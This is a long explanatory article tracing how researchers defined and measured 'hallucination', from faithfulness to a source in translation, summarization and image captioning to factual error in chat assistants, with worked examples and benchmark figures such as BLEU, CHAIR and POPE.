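# How the definition of hallucination changed from translation systems to chat assistants

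## What can a generated text be unfaithful to?

In AI research, hallucination usually refers to machine-written text that reads smoothly but includes content with no proper basis. Researchers have not always agreed on what that basis should be. Between 2017 and 2020, people working on machine translation, image captioning and summarization used the word for output that the system's input did not support, whether or not the output was true. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT often have no such input, and as they spread, the word came to mean a false claim about the world.

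Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the standard definition of hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They explained the term by comparison with psychology, where a hallucination is a perception that feels real although nothing outside the person prompts it. Hallucinated text likewise looks as if it were based on something.

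The same output can be a hallucination under the older meaning but not under the newer one. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street in London. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Neither would be mistaken, because the first compares the reply with the passage, which it contradicts, and the second compares it with the real world, where it is true.

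### Generation with and without a source

In conditional generation, a system produces text from a given source, which it has to render, describe or condense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) calls these tasks "directed generation" and describes the output as a constrained transformation of the input. The source is a document in summarization and an image in captioning, and it may be a table of basketball scores for a program that writes match reports. Ji and colleagues note that in dialogue it can be the conversation so far, sometimes with a few sentences of background knowledge. In each case, a checker can compare the output with the source phrase by phrase.

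In open-ended generation, the prompt does not contain the information needed to check the output. Around 2020 the typical examples were stories and continuations of a given opening, where the model was expected to invent. So Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) could write in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". A factual question to a chat assistant is open-ended in the same sense, because the question does not contain its answer, but the person asking wants a true answer.

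The border between the two kinds is blurry. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* already placed some dialogue systems in between, and a chat assistant can switch between them from one message to the next, as when a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary, then asks about the law behind it. Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for systems that compose answers to questions, and observed that work in that area tended to treat world knowledge as the source. That is a very broad use of "source", and it is clearer to keep the word for the text, image or table that a system receives.

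### The source, the reference text and the world

An evaluator can compare an output with its source, with the world, or with a reference text, meaning a translation, caption or summary that a human wrote for the same input. (Honesty is separate, because it concerns what the system itself represents as true.) The reference text often can't stand in for the source. Maynez and colleagues studied systems that condense a BBC news article into one sentence, and they used the journalist's introductory sentence as the reference text. For a story about the London mayoral election, that sentence gave the year, 2016, but the rest of the article, which was the system's source, did not. An output that includes "2016" therefore matches the reference and is right about the world, but the source doesn't support it. Omitting the year would make the output more faithful to the source, even though it would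 then match the reference less closely.

Human judges do not always look at the source either. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) describes the 2005 round of a US government evaluation of translation from Arabic and Chinese. English speakers rated how much of the meaning of a human reference translation appeared in the machine translation, without consulting the original. If the human translator had made a mistake, a machine translation that got the passage right would have lost marks for differing from the reference.

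Nobody can compare a sentence with the world directly, so in practice checkers judge whether it is true using whatever records they consult. To determine whether unsupported summaries were nevertheless true, Maynez and colleagues had annotators use the article together with Wikipedia or Google Search.

An output is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it, and *factual* if its claims are true of the world, whatever the source contains. Ji and colleagues make the same distinction, but they warn that other researchers treat the source as the "fact", which makes the two terms mean the same thing. Some titles still mix the terms. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) test whether a summary agrees with its article, which is faithfulness as defined here, but their title is *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*.

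The line between factual and nonfactual text can also be unclear. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter cites a generated basketball report in which one player leads the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count the sentence as a hallucination because it leaves most readers believing something untrue, though someone checking each claim separately would probably pass it.

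### When a source supports a statement

Hallucination researchers took their definition of "support" from earlier work on textual entailment. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini defined entailment in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a competition for programs that judge pairs of texts. One text, T, entails another, H, when people would typically infer H's meaning from T. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, a later overview, gives the wording that became standard: "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true".

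This is looser than entailment in logic because it relies on ordinary background knowledge and accepts what is very probable. In one of the 2005 examples, T mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and H is the statement that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as entailment, although the cardinal could have died of his wounds in 1994. T must still support all of H, so a single unsupported detail makes H fail. Entailment is also directional. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails that there are animals outdoors, but not the reverse.

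At first the competition asked only for yes or no. In 2008 Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, in *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, made a three-way verdict part of the main task, splitting "no" in two. Their examples make the difference plain:

- *Supported* (their label is "entailment"). The text reports the death of the drummer Spencer Dryden and gives an age of 66. The statement is that Dryden died at 66.
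- *Neither supported nor contradicted* ("unknown"). A tornado hit a boy scout camp and killed four people. The statement is that it killed four boy scouts.
- *Contradicted* ("contradiction"). Falling food prices pushed inflation down. The statement is that food prices are on the increase.

The tornado case shows why the middle verdict is needed. The statement may well be true, but the text does not specify who the four people were.

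Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) give the example of two sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. To avoid this ambiguity, they built their 570,000 sentence pairs from photo captions and had workers write each new sentence about the same scene. Even so, the people who checked a sample agreed least on the neutral cases, where the first sentence neither supports nor contradicts the second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.60 for neutral cases, compared with 0.77 for contradiction and 0.72 for entailment. Any count of unsupported but uncontradicted statements is therefore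 somewhat unreliable too.

### Why word-overlap scores can reward an error

For years most researchers measured how many words an output shared with a reference text instead of asking for such verdicts. BLEU, the standard score in translation, takes the output's words and its runs of two, three and four words, computes the share of each that also occurs in the reference translations, averages these shares, and applies a penalty if the output is too short. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a score of the same name for summaries, which also counts overlapping words and word sequences. Both scores treat all words as equally important. Wang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and a second sentence that adds "not" after "am". If the first is the reference, seven of the second's eight words and five of its seven word pairs match. Adding "not"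 reverses the meaning but lowers the score no more than adding "the" in the same place would.

Word overlap is also a poor measure of faithfulness for real outputs. One system in the study by Maynez and colleagues summarized an article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. The summary changed his first name to Nigel, described him as the leader of a rival party and reported that he had won the election. It scored 45.7 out of 100 on single-word overlap, while the best system in the study averaged 38.4. Across 500 articles, ROUGE scores correlated only weakly with human judgments of faithfulness, with coefficients between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

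The scores also penalize good wording. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two translations of a sentence about an Iranian minister who boycotted a conference. The garbled translation shared 27 words with the reference translations. The one that kept the meaning shared only 24, because it used "will not attend" instead of "would boycott" and "interfering" instead of "meddling". The system that produced it ranked first with the human judges and sixth by BLEU.

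BLEU was meant for ranking whole systems over many sentences, and it could work for that purpose. Among the six fully automatic systems in the same evaluation, it accounted for 87% of the variation in how much meaning the judges found preserved. Adding the seventh entry, in which people had helped to choose and edit the phrases, reduced the figure to 14%. But researchers often relied on such scores alone. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that 98.8% reported BLEU and 74.3% reported nothing else. In summarization, researchers sometimes added human ratings of relevance and fluency, which did not test agreement with the source either. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) reports that a manual check of 200 summaries found 60 that were inconsistent with their articles.

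Newer metrics that use neural networks to compare meanings have reduced the problem but not removed it. *ACES* (2022) tested translation metrics on pairs of one good and one bad translation. Metrics that use a reference text did markedly worse when the bad translation was more similar to the reference, while metrics that work without one declined much less.

Researchers kept using word overlap to detect hallucination after they moved beyond the tasks it was first used for. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that researchers who build hallucination detectors for question answering still often label an answer as hallucinated when its ROUGE score against a reference answer falls below a threshold. When human annotators checked 200 answers, they found that this method had flagged 96% of the wrong ones, but that only 40% of the flagged answers were wrong. Most of the errors were correct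 answers flagged because of their length or phrasing. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE and an AI judge disagreed, so the rate of false alarms in everyday use is probably lower.

### Six sentences about a bridge

A small invented case keeps these comparisons apart. Suppose a system receives this source:

> The council approved the bridge on Tuesday. Work begins in May.

Suppose also that the bridge costs 4 million euros, which the source does not mention, and that work begins in June, contrary to what the source says. The source is otherwise correct. The system might produce any of six outputs, which keep the same letters from here on.

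| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | (a) The council approved the bridge. | (e) Work begins in May. |
| **Neither supported nor contradicted** | (c) The approved bridge costs 4 million. | (d) The approved bridge costs 9 million. |
| **Contradicted by the source** | (f) Work begins in June. | (b) The council rejected the bridge. |

The rows show whether an output is faithful, and only those in the top row are. The columns show whether it is factual. Summarization researchers also separate the two lower rows into extrinsic and intrinsic errors. Word overlap can't determine faithfulness or factuality, since (a) and (b), (c) and (d), and (e) and (f) differ by one word each. If the reference text is "The council approved the bridge", four of the five words in the false output (b) match it, compared with three of the six in "Councillors gave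 the bridge the go-ahead", which is correct.

Faithfulness and factuality agree on (a), which passes both tests, and on (b) and (d), which fail both. They disagree on (c) and (f), which are factual but unfaithful and so count as hallucinations only by the older definition, and on (e), which is faithful but false. A system that produced (a) and (e) equally often would always be faithful but wrong half the time.

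Case (c) is the mildest. The cost is correct and may be useful to a reader, but nobody can confirm it from the source, and a reader with only the source couldn't tell that (c) is more accurate than (d). Maynez and colleagues count both as hallucinations, but argue that a true one is acceptable if it improves the summary. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false when checked against the chosen standard. If that standard is the source, (b) and (f) are hallucinations, while (c) and (d) are unknown.

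In (e) and (f), the source conflicts with the facts, and examining either more closely won't settle which should take priority. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to declare a "conflict policy" for these cases, and the right policy depends on the task. A translator of the council's announcement has to keep the erroneous "May", but a chat assistant should answer "June" when a resident asks when the building noise will start.

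## What did translation researchers count as a hallucination?

Around 2017, translation researchers began using "hallucination" to mean output that was unrelated to the source text. Computer scientists had already used the word for three decades, mostly for something they wanted a program to do.

### Earlier uses of the word

Mjolsness (1986), in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, set out to build a neural network that removes noise from fingerprint images, such as the holes that sweat pores leave in a ridge. He planned two stages. In the first, which he called "hallucination", the network turned random input into clean patterns that looked like fingerprints but corresponded to no actual finger. In the second, he would modify the network so that a real, noisy print produced a clean pattern close to the original.

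In *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade (2000) used "hallucinating" to mean adding detail. They enlarged tiny images of faces, some only 12 by 16 pixels, to 96 by 128. For each part of the small image, their program found the training photograph that most resembled it at that spot and used the photograph's fine detail to predict what was missing. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," they wrote, and they considered this a strength of the method. Eyebrows and lips appeared in the enlarged faces although the input contained little evidence of them. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they called their method a "hallucination" algorithm.

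They judged the results against the original large photographs, so an added eyebrow was good if the person had one like it. They wanted unsupported additions that were true, like (c) in the bridge example, but risked ones that were false, like (d). The risk was real outside the program's specialty, since on a set of mostly outdoor scenes it did worse than a standard enlargement method that uses no information about faces. *AI Hallucinations*, a review of definitions by Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), found that vision researchers later also used the word for the error of detecting objects that are not there.

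*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), a blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, used the word for text generated without a source. Karpathy trained a network to predict the next character in raw Wikipedia pages, then had it generate new ones. One contained a Yahoo web address that did not exist, and Karpathy remarked that the model "just hallucinated it". His tone was amused, since nobody expected the pages to be true. But he used the word because the address did not exist, which is closer to how people now use it for chat assistants than to how translation researchers used it over the next few years.

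### Fluent text with the wrong meaning

Researchers in statistical translation reportedly used "hallucination" for a type of failure as early as the 2000s, but neural translation made the failure conspicuous. Statistical systems assembled translations from words and phrases whose translations appeared in their training data, and they often left unfamiliar words in the original language. A neural system chooses each word based on the source and the words it has already written, and the result usually reads well even when it is wrong.

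In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and statistical systems to translate German into English, each on one type of text, such as legal texts, medical texts or the Koran, and tested them on the other types. One test sentence, from film subtitles, was "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained on software texts produced "Switches to paused". The statistical system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. Koehn and Knowles were concerned about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text, because a reader who sees only the English cannot tell that "Take heed of your own souls" is wrong. Both kinds of system translated the sentence correctly when trained on all the types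 of text together.

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute the difference between statistical and neural systems to how they work. A statistical system has an explicit mechanism for covering the whole source sentence. A neural system is in effect a model of fluent English that also uses the source, with nothing forcing it to cover every part. If the source looks very different from the training text, the system may make little use of it. Their neural system, trained on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences, translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

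To measure how often this happened, one of the researchers rated 100 translations from each field without knowing which system had produced them. The ratings covered adequacy, meaning how well the translation preserved the source's content, and fluency, which the researcher judged without looking at the source. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

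| Share counted as hallucinations | Medical text | Other fields (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference translations | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, even human translations failed 2% of the time, so on medical text the neural system was no worse than the material it had learned from. Outside medicine it was far worse than the statistical system, but BLEU, which measures word overlap, did not reflect the difference. The two systems' average scores there were 11.7 and 11.8.

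### Provoking the fault with one extra word

Rating translations by hand is slow. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, which other researchers usually cite under the name of Katherine Lee, another of its authors, described a way to produce hallucinations on demand. They used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material". The idea is to make a small change to a sentence that the system can translate and see whether the translation collapses. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, ran a simplified version:

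1. Translate a sentence for which a reference translation exists. Keep it only if the output scores above 0.09 against the reference on adjusted BLEU, a variant of the BLEU score on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Insert a common token, such as a word or punctuation mark, at the start of the source sentence, and translate it again. Raunak and colleagues did this with 30 tokens, drawn at random from the 100 most common in the training text.
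3. Compare the new translation with the system's own earlier one. If it scores below 0.01, count a hallucination.

The 0.09 threshold is low and doesn't guarantee a good translation, but it excludes sentences the system could not handle in the first place. A score below 0.01 means the two translations have almost nothing in common, which is hard to explain as a harmless change of wording.

The procedure detects a sudden change in the output, from which researchers infer that the system is no longer translating the source sentence. It never compares the output with the source. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, point out that such tests do not explicitly target detachment from the source. The tests can also miss it. If a system responds to a sentence with irrelevant text every time, the first translation will normally score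 too low to pass step 1, and the sentence will be excluded before anyone changes it.

Raunak and colleagues therefore kept two categories apart. *Hallucinations under perturbation* are the ones this test finds. Suppose that a system translates the council's announcement correctly, but produces a sentence about football when someone puts "and" in front of it. *Natural hallucinations* occur when nobody has tampered with the source, and Raunak and colleagues divided them into two types:

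- A *detached* hallucination is fluent but has nothing to do with the source. A German sentence about the need for rigorous checks became "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by more in the same style.
- An *oscillatory* hallucination repeats itself. A sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas became a ramble about the United States, which "has been in the past two decades" and then "has been in the same position as the us".

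This scheme excluded output that is too short and output that copies the source, both of which Agarwal and colleagues had discussed as hallucinations. Researchers also disagreed about whether a hallucination had to be fluent. Müller and colleagues required at least some fluency, while Raunak and colleagues counted a severely inadequate translation as a natural hallucination whether or not it was fluent. Maleki and colleagues found similar variation in their review, where translation papers described hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" or "abnormal and unrelated".

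### Which errors did not count

Most mistranslations are not hallucinations in this sense. Suppose the announcement about the bridge is in German and a system translates its first sentence as (b), "The council rejected the bridge". The error is serious, but the output is too close to the correct translation, (a), for the perturbation test to flag it, and it is still tied to the source, which is also about a council and a bridge. Koehn and Knowles give a similar, real example, in which a neural system translated a German sentence about police closing in on a man as saying that they "stabbed him". Apart from the verb, the translation follows the source.

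The hand ratings were less strict than the definitions. Müller and colleagues defined hallucinations as translations unrelated to the source, but they counted every fluent translation that the annotator judged inadequate as a hallucination. An annotator could well judge (b) inadequate because it reverses the meaning. Their 35% rate may therefore include some ordinary mistranslations, and it is not comparable with rates from the perturbation test.

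None of these definitions depends on whether the output is true. If a system translated the council's announcement as "Paris is the capital of France", the output would be true but still a clear example of a detached hallucination. Correcting the source's "May" to "June", as in (f), would be a translation error, but too small to count as a hallucination.

### Why systems lose the source

Raunak and colleagues looked for one cause in memorization. They trained ten systems on different random selections from a set of 160,000 German and English sentence pairs, so that each pair was part of the training data for some systems and not for others. The memorization value of a pair is the difference between two averages:

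*memorization value = average score on the pair when it was in the training data − average score when it was not*

A high value means that the systems translate the sentence well only if they were trained on it. The highest values were for odd material such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which is translated in the training data as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble".

They then ran the perturbation test on the 100 most memorized sentences and on 100 random others. Of the memorized sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, against 1 of the random ones. In total, 431 insertions caused hallucinations in the memorized group and 1 did in the random group. These figures came from scoring translations with chrF, which measures overlapping sequences of characters. With BLEU the gap was 42 to 2, and when they counted only translations that matched the reference exactly, it shrank to 8 to 4. Memorization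 clearly matters, but the size of its effect depends a good deal on how it is measured.

This explains hallucinations under perturbation. Raunak and colleagues suspected that natural hallucinations came from faulty training data, because developers collect sentence pairs automatically from the web and some pairs don't belong together. They added about 21,000 deliberately mismatched pairs to the training data in four patterns and tested each resulting system on the same 21 sentences.

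| Mismatched pairs added | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 different sources, each with its own unrelated translation | 7 of 21 were natural hallucinations | 3 of 21 |
| 21,000 different sources that share 21 unrelated translations | 9 of 21, of which 8 were copied from the training data | 2 of 21, both copied |
| 21 sources, each paired with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 of 21 were oscillatory | 10 of 21 |
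| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The system reproduced the wrong translations exactly | Same result |

A system trained without the mismatched pairs produced no hallucinations on these sentences. The type of fault depended on the type of noise. When many sources shared a few wrong translations, the system would reuse one of them for a sentence it had never seen. For example, it translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". When one source had a thousand conflicting translations, the system tended to repeat itself within a translation. The exact rates mean little with only 21 test sentences, but the contrast appears in both directions of translation.

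Developers could not have detected the problem in these systems from BLEU scores on the ordinary test set alone. From German to English, the scores ranged from 33.3 to 34.0, compared with 33.65 for the system without added noise.

These faults can also pass from one system to the next, since developers often train new translation systems on the output of older ones. Raunak and colleagues automatically estimated the number of likely hallucinations in such data. They counted 41 in the original training pairs, 120 in translations of the same sources by a system trained on those pairs, and 688 in translations of those sources by the system trained with shared wrong translations.

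Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found another cause in the training procedure. During training, a system usually predicts each word of a human translation given the correct earlier words. In use, it has only its own earlier words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. A system that has learned to rely heavily on the preceding words may continue a translation that began with an error.

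Wang and Sennrich tested this with the same medical training data that Müller and colleagues had used. They took source sentences from other fields and compared the probability the system assigned to the correct translation with the probability it assigned to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words, and after that the probabilities were similar. So if the system started on the wrong sentence, the source did little to correct it. One of their systems translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", which sounds like a warning from a patient leaflet.

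They then trained the systems further with a method that avoids exposure bias. It samples whole translations from the system and rewards those that match the reference text well. The hallucination rate outside medicine fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the system and from 33% to 26% in another. Most of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias can only be part of the explanation. The annotators agreed moderately on adequacy, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

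Searching more widely for a probable translation increased hallucinations. Translation systems can keep several partial translations as they work and choose the most probable one at the end. In one version, increasing the number kept from 1 to 50 raised the share of hallucinations from 27% to 39%. Wang and Sennrich attribute this to the same weakness, because a wider search is more likely to keep a bad opening, and the words that follow then do little to lower the translation's probability.

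These high rates come from systems trained on a narrow range of text. When Müller and colleagues trained their neural system on all five fields instead of medicine alone, its average BLEU score outside medicine rose from 11.7 to 35.4. The medical system had done badly on subtitles and software texts because it hadn't been trained on anything like them, not because they were especially hard to translate.

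### Rare cases and how to find them

Guerreiro and colleagues write that hallucinations on ordinary text are much rarer in translation than in summarization or question answering. They suggest that this may be because translation is less open-ended. Translation's narrower definition of hallucination probably also lowers the rate, which makes the low rate less reassuring than it sounds. A summary with one wrong name can count as a hallucination, while a translation with the same error is usually just called a mistranslation.

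Researchers had mostly studied small systems for one well-resourced language pair before Guerreiro and colleagues examined larger multilingual models. They tested M2M-100, a family of translation models covering 100 languages, along with a smaller model derived from it and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. For their perturbation test, they added spelling mistakes, capitalization errors and extra words to English text and had the models translate it into 31 languages. Average hallucination rates stayed below 0.3% for every model, whether the target languages had little, moderate or ample training data. For the five languages with the most data, four of the five models produced no hallucinations.

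Natural hallucinations were less evenly spread across translation directions. The M2M models' rates were well above 10% in some directions, mainly for languages with little training data and for translation out of English. Hallucination was therefore rare for people translating between major languages but could be routine for speakers of smaller ones. Some of the output was toxic, which Guerreiro and colleagues traced to the training data. Larger models did not always hallucinate less. In the perturbation test, the small derived model had a lower average rate than the 12-billion-parameter model it came from for languages with little or moderate data. Its developers had trained it on equal amounts of text for each language pair, which may have helped.

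ChatGPT's faults were different. Most were outputs in the wrong language, outputs longer than the source called for, or failures to translate at all. These are serious translation failures, but they don't fit well under the labels "detached" and "oscillatory", which researchers had developed for dedicated translation systems.

Finding such cases in everyday use requires a method that works without a reference text, because people translate texts that nobody has translated yet. One approach is to compare the meaning of the source and the output. Guerreiro and colleagues did this with LaBSE, a program that scores the similarity of two sentences in different languages, because earlier researchers had used it to detect natural hallucinations. A detached translation should score low, but (b) might well pass because it is about the same council and bridge as the source.

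Another approach is to look inside the system. A neural translation system assigns weights, known as *attention*, to the source words as it produces each word of the output. Agarwal and colleagues found characteristic patterns in these weights when a system hallucinated. Raunak and colleagues found a similar pattern in the memorized sentences that were prone to hallucination. The weights were concentrated on fewer source words, and 35% of the attention went to the last token of the source, compared with 25% for random sentences.

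Once a detector has flagged a translation, the simplest remedy is to translate the sentence again with another system. Guerreiro and colleagues found that this worked poorly when the second model shared the first one's architecture and training data, because it tended to hallucinate on the same sentences. Using a model that differed more from the first improved overall translation quality substantially and could eliminate oscillatory hallucinations.

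## How were invented details counted in image captions and data reports?

Translation researchers had to judge how far a whole sentence had strayed from its source. Captions and reports based on tables allow a more exact check, because someone can list the objects in a photograph or the values in a table. A program can then count the items in the output that are not on the list.

### Checking a caption against a list of objects

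Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, counted a hallucination whenever a caption named an object that was not in the picture. Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), relies on MSCOCO, a large collection of photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 types, such as people, benches and dining tables. People also wrote captions for each photograph. CHAIR has three steps:

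1. Put each word of the system's caption in the singular and use a list of synonyms to match it to one of the 80 types. "Player" becomes "person", and "hot dog" does not count as a dog.
2. List the objects that are really in the picture, by combining the outlined objects with those that the human captions mention.
3. Compare the two lists and compute two rates.

*per-object rate = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned*

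*per-caption rate = captions that mention an absent object ÷ all captions*

Step 2 needs both the annotators' outlines and the human captions because each misses some objects. Annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables" in their captions, and human captions leave out much of what is in a picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone raised the measured hallucination rate, because it counted objects that were in the picture as invented.

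One system captioned a photograph "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption mentions three listed objects (a person, a cell phone and a bench), but the picture has no bench. Its per-object rate is therefore one third, and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. Another system wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone", which scores zero on both measures. The caption with the bench still scored higher on CIDEr, 0.87 to 0.54. CIDEr is a standard score that compares a caption's wording with human captions.

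CHAIR has no category for claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like (c) and (d) in the bridge example. The annotators were supposed to outline every object of the 80 types, so CHAIR counts any such object missing from the list as absent from the picture. This makes counting simple, but it relies on the annotators having missed nothing.

The 2018 systems named an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions. A better CIDEr score did not guarantee a lower rate. Some developers trained their systems directly to raise CIDEr. When Rohrbach and colleagues compared five systems with and without this training, CIDEr rose for all five, while the share of hallucinated captions rose for three, fell for one and stayed the same for the other. The largest increase was in TopDown, from 8.4% to 13.6%, while its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2. In a different system, training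 that rewarded captions another network could not tell from human ones reduced the share of hallucinated captions from 10.7% to 8.2%, but also lowered CIDEr from 100.4 to 79.3.

### Word habits and misread pictures

These systems invented dining tables more often than any other object, typically after words like "sitting" or "on top of". This suggested that they were completing a familiar phrase instead of describing the picture. Rohrbach and colleagues tested the idea by comparing each system's errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other given only the preceding words of the caption.

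- *Image consistency* is the probability that the image model gives to the object in question.
- *Language consistency* is 1 divided by the word's rank among the language model's guesses, so the top guess scores 1 and the fourth scores 0.25.

One system captioned an image of a plate of broccoli "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the image showed no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", so the error seems to come from word patterns the language model had learned.

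To see whether this held more generally, they removed parts of TopDown one at a time. Removing its information about where things were in the picture raised the share of hallucinated captions from 14.2% to 25.7%. The more a version hallucinated, the more its errors tended to resemble the language model's rather than the image model's. This correlation comes from only a few versions of one system, but it fits how a related system changed during training. That system's errors resembled the language model's early on and the image model's later, which suggests that it learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture.

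An invented object can also affect the rest of the caption. When the researchers blocked TopDown from naming absent objects, the words after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time. In some captions, inventing a cat had led the model to invent a chair as well.

Word habits are still a common explanation for hallucination in vision-language models, which are chat models that accept images. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, argue that these models retain the visual information but let language habits override it. Misreading the picture also causes errors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, asked LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model from 2023, about 1,500 objects that were not in the pictures, and it wrongly said that 453 of them were. For 136 of these errors, the researchers covered the object that the model had attended to most,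 which corrected 23.5% of the answers. Covering an equally large area elsewhere corrected only 2.2%. In the cases corrected by covering the object, the model had apparently mistaken it for another, such as a motorcycle for a bicycle.

### Asking yes or no

CHAIR was designed for systems that wrote one short sentence. The length of a chat model's answer depends on how the user words the request, and this changes the result. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and found that 32.7% of its captions mentioned objects that were not in the image. When they asked for "a brief description", the rate was 62.7%.

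They proposed to ask about objects directly, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), has six questions for each of 500 photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. It comes in three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- *Random*: any of the 80 types that is not in the picture.
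- *Popular*: the types that are most common in the whole collection.
- *Adversarial*: the types that most often appear together with what is in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a computer mouse.

The main score, F1, combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that it confirms. A model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7 out of 100. In 2023, three of the five models nearly always did so on the adversarial questions, saying "yes" at least 98% of the time and being right about half the time. The best model, InstructBLIP, was right 74% of the time.

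The researchers reported that POPE was more stable than CHAIR when prompts were reworded. LLaVA's F1 score on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.8 across four wordings of the question, while its per-object CHAIR rate had a standard deviation of 3.2 across four wordings of the caption request. This is weaker evidence than it looks because LLaVA said "yes" to almost everything, which would keep its F1 score near 66.7 however the question was worded.

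POPE also differs from CHAIR because it tests whether a model agrees when someone else suggests an object, while CHAIR counts the objects that the model mentions unprompted. A model that overlooks a real chair loses points on POPE although it has invented nothing. Mentioning objects unprompted and agreeing that suggested ones were present were closely related in the models where the researchers could compare them. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 2,748 objects in total, and only five of those appeared in their captions.

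Neither test catches every kind of caption error. Both miss a blue bus described as red, or a man said to be riding a horse that he is leading. CHAIR also misses an invented bridge, because bridges are not among its 80 object types. Later tests fill some of these gaps. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the yes-or-no questions to attributes, and part of a broader benchmark called MME includes questions about number, position and color.

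### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both CHAIR and POPE. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2025) calls POPE the most commonly used benchmark for object hallucination. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, says that no single measure has become standard and that researchers usually report the two together.

Newer models do better on CHAIR under the same conditions. In *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026), 49.8% of LLaVA-1.5's captions named an absent object, compared with 31.4% for the more recent Qwen2-VL. In *Contrast Where It Matters*, five small open models from around 2025 named an absent object in 16.2% to 20.4% of captions when the limit was 64 tokens, and in 26.0% to 33.6% when it was 128. *Beyond Logits* (2026) reports rates of 20.8% to 28.3% for two sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL, depending on size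 and settings. These studies test ways of changing how a model picks its words, which requires access to its inner workings. Their figures are therefore for open models and are weak evidence about the largest commercial assistants.

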